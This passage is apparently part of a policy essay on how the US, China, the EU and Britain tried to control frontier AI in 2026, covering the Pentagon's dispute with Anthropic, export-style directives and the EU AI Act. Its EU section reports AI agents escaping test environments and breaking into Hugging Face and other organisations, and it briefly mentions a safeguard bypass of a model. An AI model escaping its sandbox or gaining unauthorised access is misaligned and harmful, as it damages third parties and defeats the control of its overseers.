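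The Pentagon answered that a supplier may not veto something the law permits. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. A limit can matter even to an army that does not plan to break it, because someone has to decide the doubtful cases. According to Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An exception would be useless if the call took ten minutes and hostile drones were two minutes away.

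Michael also worried that Anthropic might disable its software, because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked that use to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon before it acted that Anthropic did not object to that use.

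Thayer (2026) makes a more general case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that Anthropic can criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what their equipment will do. This is a good argument for buying from someone else, which Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do.

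Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential. They are less contradictory as bargaining tactics, since either would have hurt Anthropic and both were meant to get the same concession. The demand closely fits the takeover view, because Hegseth wanted both the technology and the power to decide how it was used.

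### The label

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for agencies that needed it. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the handover. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

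The deal with OpenAI shows that the government was blocking one supplier of AI, not AI itself. The breadth of the ban is harder to explain. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal housing finance agency also cut off Claude, although neither runs military operations that a supplier could veto. None of the four views would have led anyone to expect that, and a wish to punish Anthropic explains it better.

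More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that the full punitive measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day in March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The laws define the risk differently, so the results are less contradictory than they look.

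| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system | Anyone might manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the label and Trump's ban | 8 April: the judges refused to suspend the label |
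| Main ruling | 27 August: the label and most of the ban were unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The judges based their April ruling on which side would suffer more from a mistake. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They still expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, so they sped up the case.

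By August the government had weakened its own argument in California. It had first claimed that Anthropic might have a hidden way into models already in military use, but it then backed away and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael had written in a four-page memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of distrust in the record until the negotiations became public, and concluded that officials had retaliated against protected speech.

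The Pentagon also kept seeking Anthropic's work after applying the label. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei, apparently with new contract language attached, and wrote "I think we are very close here". His memo from two days earlier had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin saw this as proof that nobody really feared sabotage. It is strong evidence, since a military that feared sabotage would be unlikely to rush into a contract with the company. But the government may equally have been using the label to get better terms, and Lin herself thought officials would probably have made a deal quietly after punishing the company.

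The Washington judges were less interested in motive. Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The company might be unable to turn off a model already in use, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon can't keep an old version forever. The majority also found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused the contract term, rather than because it campaigned for AI safety.

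Whether new versions are dangerous depends on how well the Pentagon can test them. The department and its cloud suppliers test each version before they deploy it, but government lawyers argued at a July hearing that a model is too large and opaque to examine like a piece of hardware, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). If they're right, the Pentagon has the same problem with OpenAI's models. Anthropic's refusal still gives it a reason to interfere that a more compliant supplier lacks. That is a reason for caution, but not much evidence that Anthropic would interfere.

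The two courts could both be partly right about motive. The Washington case was only about excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a refused contract term could well explain. Lin also had to judge Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Retaliation is most convincing as an explanation for those wider measures.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's reading survives, officials will be able to overrule any AI supplier to the military without buying a stake in it, and that power would help a takeover more than anything the Pentagon had won by negotiation.

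A week after Lin's August ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). He may have been correct, though he sounded defiant of the court, because Lin had no power over the label under the 2018 law. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the appeals court's ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing,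 because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

### Mythos and the directive of June 2026

While the lawsuits went on, the government was becoming more interested in Anthropic's newest work. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, under which it would release Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials, only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic chose this limit itself, and it briefed several agencies before anyone outside the company got access.

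Ten days later senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Seven weeks before the meeting, Trump had written that the government neither needed nor wanted Anthropic's technology. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. By then her injunction had suspended the ban, so agencies were allowed but not required to use the model. This roughly fits the takeover view, which predicts that a state will want a technology with obvious military value even when it is quarreling with the developer.

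In June Trump signed an executive order that offered developers a voluntary scheme for letting officials examine models before public release. On its own this is a mild measure. It fits the view that governments respond to danger, but the government could also have wanted an early look at what its companies could do.

The directive of 12 June was much stricter. It required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality that evening.

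According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials cited national security in their letter but no specific concern. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the reported bypass was narrow, had exposed only minor, known flaws, and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It argued that nobody could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to every company.

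A company that has just lost access to its customers has a strong incentive to understate the problem, and the government has not published a comparable account of its reasons. Anthropic's claim about other models is still useful because outsiders could in principle check it. Anthropic also said that American and British government testers had helped look for weaknesses before the launch. If so, testing the model in advance did not stop officials from changing their minds later.

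The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The restrictions followed a report of danger and ended eighteen days later, which looks more like a safety response than an attempt to keep a rival weak. However, the public can't tell whether Anthropic fixed something or officials decided that the problem had never been serious, which weakens this interpretation.

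The rule applied only to foreigners, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 without breaking it. The motive may have been rivalry with other countries, but officials may instead have chosen the rule because existing law allowed it. American export controls treat giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, and they don't cover sales from one American to another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in using these controls on frontier models.

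Export controls had failed to stop Philip Zimmermann's encryption program once people had copied it, but Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's log of that evening, records that access stopped at 9:59 p.m. An order to one company had removed a product with hundreds of millions of users in less than five hours. The same order would not have stopped people from using a model whose files anyone could download.

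### Who chooses the customers

OpenAI was next, agreeing in late June to let the government preview GPT-5.6, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). OpenAI had made its deal with the Pentagon in February, on the day Anthropic lost its own, so officials had no obvious quarrel with it. OpenAI's case is the best evidence that the controls on releases were not just a continuation of the fight with Anthropic.

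In July, CNBC reported that the White House had begun deciding which organisations could use AI companies' most powerful security models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays the story, which relies on two unnamed people. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen who could join their limited-access schemes, but now needed the government's approval. The White House said that participation was voluntary.

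Both versions can be true, because a company may volunteer out of fear of the consequences of refusing. Suppose a company would lose $50 million by waiting for officials to approve its customers, and $1 billion if officials ordered its model off the market. It should agree to wait if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than five percentage points. A company might have put the chance of an order near zero before June, but an increase of five points would have seemed plausible after Anthropic lost two models in an evening.

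If the two sources are right, this is the clearest case of takeover in the sequence, because officials would be overruling companies' choice of customers, one of the main decisions a business makes, without owning the companies. If the sources are wrong and the White House only gives advice, the arrangement is closer to the ordinary contact between any government and a company that sells hacking tools. Two anonymous sources are not enough to settle the question, and the written rules are not available to check.

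The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to hand over the most important documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

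There can be good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knows them can train a model to pass, and a foreign government could learn from them what American officials fear most. These are much weaker reasons to withhold who runs the tests, what happens when a model fails and how a company can appeal. A government that was mainly responding to public distrust would have wanted people to see those details, because safeguards don't reassure people who can't see them. Withholding them counts in favour of the takeover view, which predicts that a state will add secrecy of its own once it gains access.

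### The argument over nationalisation

By autumn the administration's actions differed from its statements. Trump opposed a slowdown and new regulation, but the task force he set up in October later demanded safety audits. The president's statements alone would place the United States under encouragement, while the executive branch's actions would place it somewhere between restriction and takeover.

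Anthropic, the company that fought the Pentagon hardest, also asked for more government power over its products. In its June statement, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it did so through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Amodei asked for such a law again in the autumn. The company objected to officials being able to act without published rules or evidence.

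David Sacks had mocked Amodei's plan by comparing it to the offices that issue driving licences, and Adam Thierer had argued against central control of AI. Their position has merit because a licensing office tends to stay in place, whereas the June directive lasted less than three weeks.

But the comparison with driving licences also works against Sacks. Licensing offices are slow and unpopular, but a driver can read the rules, retake the test and appeal, whereas Anthropic had no published standard to meet in June. If the reports from July are accurate, the United States already had a kind of licensing, and the choice was between doing it under a law and doing it informally by telephone. Thierer can consistently reject both, but it is harder for an administration to reject licensing under a law while practising the informal kind.

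The case for stronger government control starts from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over two limits in a contract, which gives some support to Ben Thompson's warning about independent power built on AI. If a company's model becomes essential to the armed forces, its terms of service become a matter of national defence. Full nationalisation would remove the supplier's veto, but it would also let the people who would carry out mass surveillance decide whether to allow it, which Anthropic's limits were meant to prevent.

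The government never came close to owning the AI companies in 2026. The Cairo Review's three stages of visibility, conditional permission and operational integration are a better measure of how far its involvement had gone. The June directive went beyond visibility to conditional permission, as did the approval of customers, if it happened. Military use of Claude since 2024 already involved some operational integration, so the stages did not arrive in order. The most forceful threat of the year, to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, came in February, before any of the release controls.

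### Which motive fits

A desire to punish a critic explains much of what the government did in February, but much less of what it did in the summer. If punishment had been its only aim, it would not have asked OpenAI for a preview, and it would be unlikely to have discussed collaboration with the critic in April.

Concern about safety is the most natural explanation of the June directive, but it can't account for the Pentagon's demands. Amodei was warning that Claude might make deadly mistakes if it ran weapons unsupervised. Officials who were mainly worried about dangerous AI would have had reason to welcome the limit on that use, or at least to keep it until someone had shown that the model was reliable.

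Competition with China doesn't explain the label well either. Hegseth himself had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and removing it during a war deprived the armed forces of a model they valued. Competition does help explain why Trump refused to slow the industry down and why no official tried to stop American companies from building more powerful models.

That leaves the wish for control, the only motive present through most of the year. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote that such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. Officials rarely state a concern about power so openly. But they were describing the state's authority over a private company. Nothing in the record suggests that either man expected Claude to help anyone remove him from office, so the political replacement effect explains little here. Trump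 called Anthropic a "radical left" company, and Amodei told his staff that the company was suffering for not supporting the president. Party politics may well have made the punishment harsher, but it doesn't explain why officials also made demands of OpenAI.

The dispute also counts against the belief that secrecy makes governments harsh. Anthropic had stated its two limits openly in its contracts, and for two years they caused no trouble. The Pentagon turned on the company after Amodei argued his case in the press. In April, when Anthropic briefed officials privately before releasing Mythos, it got meetings at the White House. Public disagreement was what angered officials in February, and a more secretive company might have avoided it.

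## China, the European Union and Britain on advanced AI

In 2026 American officials fought over who would control AI, but none seems to have worried about losing their own jobs because of it. Both may be peculiar to the United States, which holds competitive elections and is home to most of the leading developers. China's ruling party does not hold competitive elections and has long feared organised opposition. The European Union and Britain hold them, but the companies they most need to influence are American.

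### Ant Group and the party's rich rivals

On 3 November 2020, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Ant, the billionaire Jack Ma's payments and lending company, had expected to raise about $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Ten days before the suspension, Ma told an audience in Shanghai, including senior officials, that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops and that regulators were holding back innovation.

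Regulators had a financial reason to worry about Ant. It had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans, but banks and other investors had put up about 98% of the money. Draft rules issued on 2 November would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If that rule had covered all of Ant's loans, the company's own share would have risen from about 43 billion yuan to 645 billion.

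Financial risk is a weaker explanation for the timing, because the securities regulator already knew how Ant funded its loans when it approved the sale in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping, the party's leader, personally decided to stop the sale, and later that Ant's less visible investors included people with ties to political families that might challenge him. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, this is one of the closest modern matches to the political replacement effect, because the sale would have enriched people who might help to replace the ruler.

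The government soon put pressure on other companies too. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba, Ant's sister company, 18.2 billion yuan. That July officials ordered app stores to drop the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it sold shares in New York. They also banned profit-making in much of the school tutoring industry. Officials gave different reasons for these measures, including monopoly, data security and the cost of raising children. Tutoring companies are unlikely to have looked like rivals for power, so fear of rich challengers probably explains only part of the campaign.

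The party never blocked the technology, and people kept paying and borrowing by phone. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and Xi received him and other entrepreneurs in Beijing in February 2025. By then Alibaba was one of the country's leading AI developers. This looks more like Japan after 1868 than the Habsburg court's refusal of factories. Japan's new government took away the great lords' powers and then worked closely with a few wealthy families.

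### What a Chinese model may say

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Chinese internet censors were already most concerned with posts that could cause crowds to gather, and the filing rule extends that concern to chatbots. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing.

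The rules don't cover models that a company or laboratory keeps from the Chinese public. Unreleased models can also be dangerous, so officials seem to have worried more about what citizens might read than about what a model could do.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 set out how companies should test their models. Each company needed at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those asked in a test. The company also needed at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. The model could refuse no more than 5% of those asked, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

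The government also promotes the technology heavily. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027. The Cairo Review describes how officials push state-owned companies to build computing capacity and how they use government purchases to draw private firms into national projects. Police forces had already become important customers for facial recognition, especially after local unrest.

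It calls this approach "state steering". Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the 2023 rules commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". In July 2026, Xi likewise encouraged open-source AI and called for it to be controllable.

The model that Coşgel and colleagues applied to Ottoman printing helps show how the two aims can support each other. In it, the ruler limits a technology more tightly the more its use weakens the ruler's ability to collect revenue. The number k measures this effect, and a lower k means a greater loss. At k = −0.5, the ruler allows no further use once output has doubled. If content filters make the technology less politically harmful and raise k to −0.2, the ruler lets output grow fivefold and collects two and a half times as much revenue. k is fixed in the model, but a government that can change it has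 good reason to both filter and promote a technology.

Steering therefore blocks some uses of AI and encourages the rest. Under the content rules alone, companies still decide what to build and whom to sell it to, so the rules are not a takeover. But the Chinese government has also begun to limit those decisions.

### Keeping models and researchers in China

In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. New rules in June tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese technology or data. The commerce ministry then met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also raised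 the possibility of restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

Since early 2026, the Chinese government has also required some leading researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission to travel abroad. In September, officials told some executives that their spouses and children needed permission too, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. This was not a general ban, and it's unclear how many families it covers. The same month, a new regulation let officials stop citizens judged a danger to "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

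On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describe the draft:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data | Export ban |
| Agents for defence or critical information infrastructure | Export ban |
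| Models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or with certain world-leading abilities | Possible restrictions |
| New open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| Use of a model through a website, app or programming interface | No control |
| Technology already public | No control |

The draft would let a Chinese company sell its model's answers abroad while the state controls who gets the model's files. In June, by contrast, the United States barred foreigners from even using two Anthropic models. China may be more lenient about use because its companies are trying to win foreign customers with low prices and open models. The Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is still allowing open releases while making clear that it can stop them.

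These measures are good evidence for the takeover view. The new and proposed controls apply to files, founders and engineers, all of which can leave the country, unlike data centres. Fear of domestic critics would not explain why the government worries about engineers taking holidays abroad. The measures also came during a contest with the United States, when Chinese officials were reportedly afraid that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software.

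Military use supports the takeover view less clearly. According to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies already depend on private models. An American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces, but the official worked for a rival government and gave little public proof.

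### Europe's powers over American models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The first enforcement cases under the EU's AI rules are likely to concern AI agents that escaped their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI's models exploited flaws in a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The Commission's AI Office sent both companies questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*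 (2026) first reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office therefore demanded more information before any penalty, as one would expect of officials who can still inspect. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was studying the answers. Formal proceedings could begin that month or slip into January, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

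Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the companies could argue that this plainly includes an agent in a security test. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. An agent that reaches the real world by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

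The Commission can reasonably reply that, for the most powerful models, the Act also requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks that arise from "development", a duty that would mean little if development were always exempt. This argument is stronger if a company had already released the model in Europe, or did so later, because the company then clearly has duties under the Act. Timing could also be a difficulty, because the duties have applied since August 2025 but the break-ins happened in July 2026, just before the Commission gained its powers to enforce them.

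If the exemption covers the break-ins, European law would be weakest when developers know least about what a model will do. If it doesn't, some ordinary laboratory research might need supervision that lawmakers meant only for products.

### How much dependence matters

Europeans have reason to fear depending on American AI. When the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners in June, the company switched off two models for everyone, and European customers had no say. The EU has set out to finance its own large AI data centres. Henna Virkkunen, who announced the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, is the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty.

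Some governments were less worried about AI when a domestic company was building it, and this also affected the law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and suggested codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, its most promising AI company. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules and largely won.

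Safety is still the better explanation for the planned investigations. The Commission is looking into the two companies whose models broke into other organisations' systems, and the same duties apply to European developers. Europe's dependence on American models may even discourage the Commission from acting. No European company could fully replace OpenAI or Anthropic, so ordering their models off the market would hurt European users. President Trump has also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules harm American firms. If the Commission stayed silent after a similar break-in by a model from the French company Mistral, that would suggest that the company's nationality mattered more than the danger.

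### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. The government's AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute also cited signs that companies were already using AI to build AI. OpenAI, for instance, had valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

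Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
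- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals and other dangerous users.

Three of these aims concern safety or information, and none would give a government ownership of a model or a right to use it first. Burnham also said that "elected governments" must shape AI's future, and a British spokesperson had said much the same about decisions on encrypted data. That is a claim about who should hold power, but the proposal would give governments far less power than the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic.

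Britain has been slow to impose binding rules on AI developers at home. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, but two years later the government had still not introduced a bill. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. His November announcement did include a cybersecurity bill, a new cabinet committee on AI and £500 million to test models and protect against attacks.

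A country may reasonably wait for others if it fears that strict rules would drive developers away. The AI Security Institute also relies on companies to let it test models early, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and a hostile company might stop doing so. Britain was still willing to send Apple a secret order over encrypted backups, but the main difference may be that ministers already had a law for that and would need a new one for AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Britain's hope of acting as an honest broker. The role suits a country without a frontier developer of its own, as Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner.

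### One phrase, three policies

Officials in all three places used almost the same words in the autumn of 2026. China's commerce ministry wanted to ensure that AI "remains under human control", Virkkunen said that it must stay under human "direction, oversight and control", and Burnham said that humans must always retain control. Yet China drafted export controls, the EU asked for documents, and Britain proposed a treaty-like agreement. We can learn little if anything about the governments' motives from this shared language, and more from their circumstances.

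| | China | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime security | The party is entrenched but fears organised opposition | AI gives no clear rival a way to replace officials | Voters and party colleagues can remove a prime minister, but AI favours no particular challenger |
| Foreign competition | Direct contest with the United States | Fear of dependence on American companies | Fear of losing access and investment |
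| Ownership of leading companies | Mostly Chinese and private | Mostly American | Mostly American |
| Main response | Content rules, heavy promotion, travel limits and proposed export controls | Binding safety rules and inspection | Testing, spending and diplomacy |

The takeover view fits the evidence best overall, provided takeover can mean control without ownership. China and the United States have very different political systems, yet both moved to control who could use or obtain their companies' best models. Having leading companies at home seems to matter more here than whether a government faces elections.

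The view that governments respond to danger explains the details better in the EU and Britain, where officials asked mainly for tests and incident reports. But these officials had fewer alternatives, since neither the EU nor Britain can easily take control of a company in California. Slow policymaking explains why Britain has no bill and accounts for some of the EU's caution.

The view that governments block technologies that threaten their power is weakest as an account of AI as a whole. China's government has the most to fear from free discussion, yet it has promoted AI energetically. Fear of losing power has shaped the technology there without stopping it, and helps explain why the government halted Ant's share sale and limited what chatbots may say.

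Three cases are too few to separate these causes. China is the only autocracy among them and the only one with several leading AI companies, so either fact could explain its proposed export limits. Adding the United States helps, but its similarities to China aren't independent evidence because the two governments watch and copy each other. The EU, a union of states, also lacks an army or intelligence service like those of the other governments, and it may want less control simply because it has less use for a weapon.

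A change in which country leads in AI would make it easier to tell these causes apart. If Mistral built the world's best model and France then restricted foreign access to it, that would support the takeover view, because only the location of the technology would have changed while the politics stayed the same. If France required only the safety tests it already accepts, the similarity between Washington and Beijing would seem more likely to come from their rivalry.
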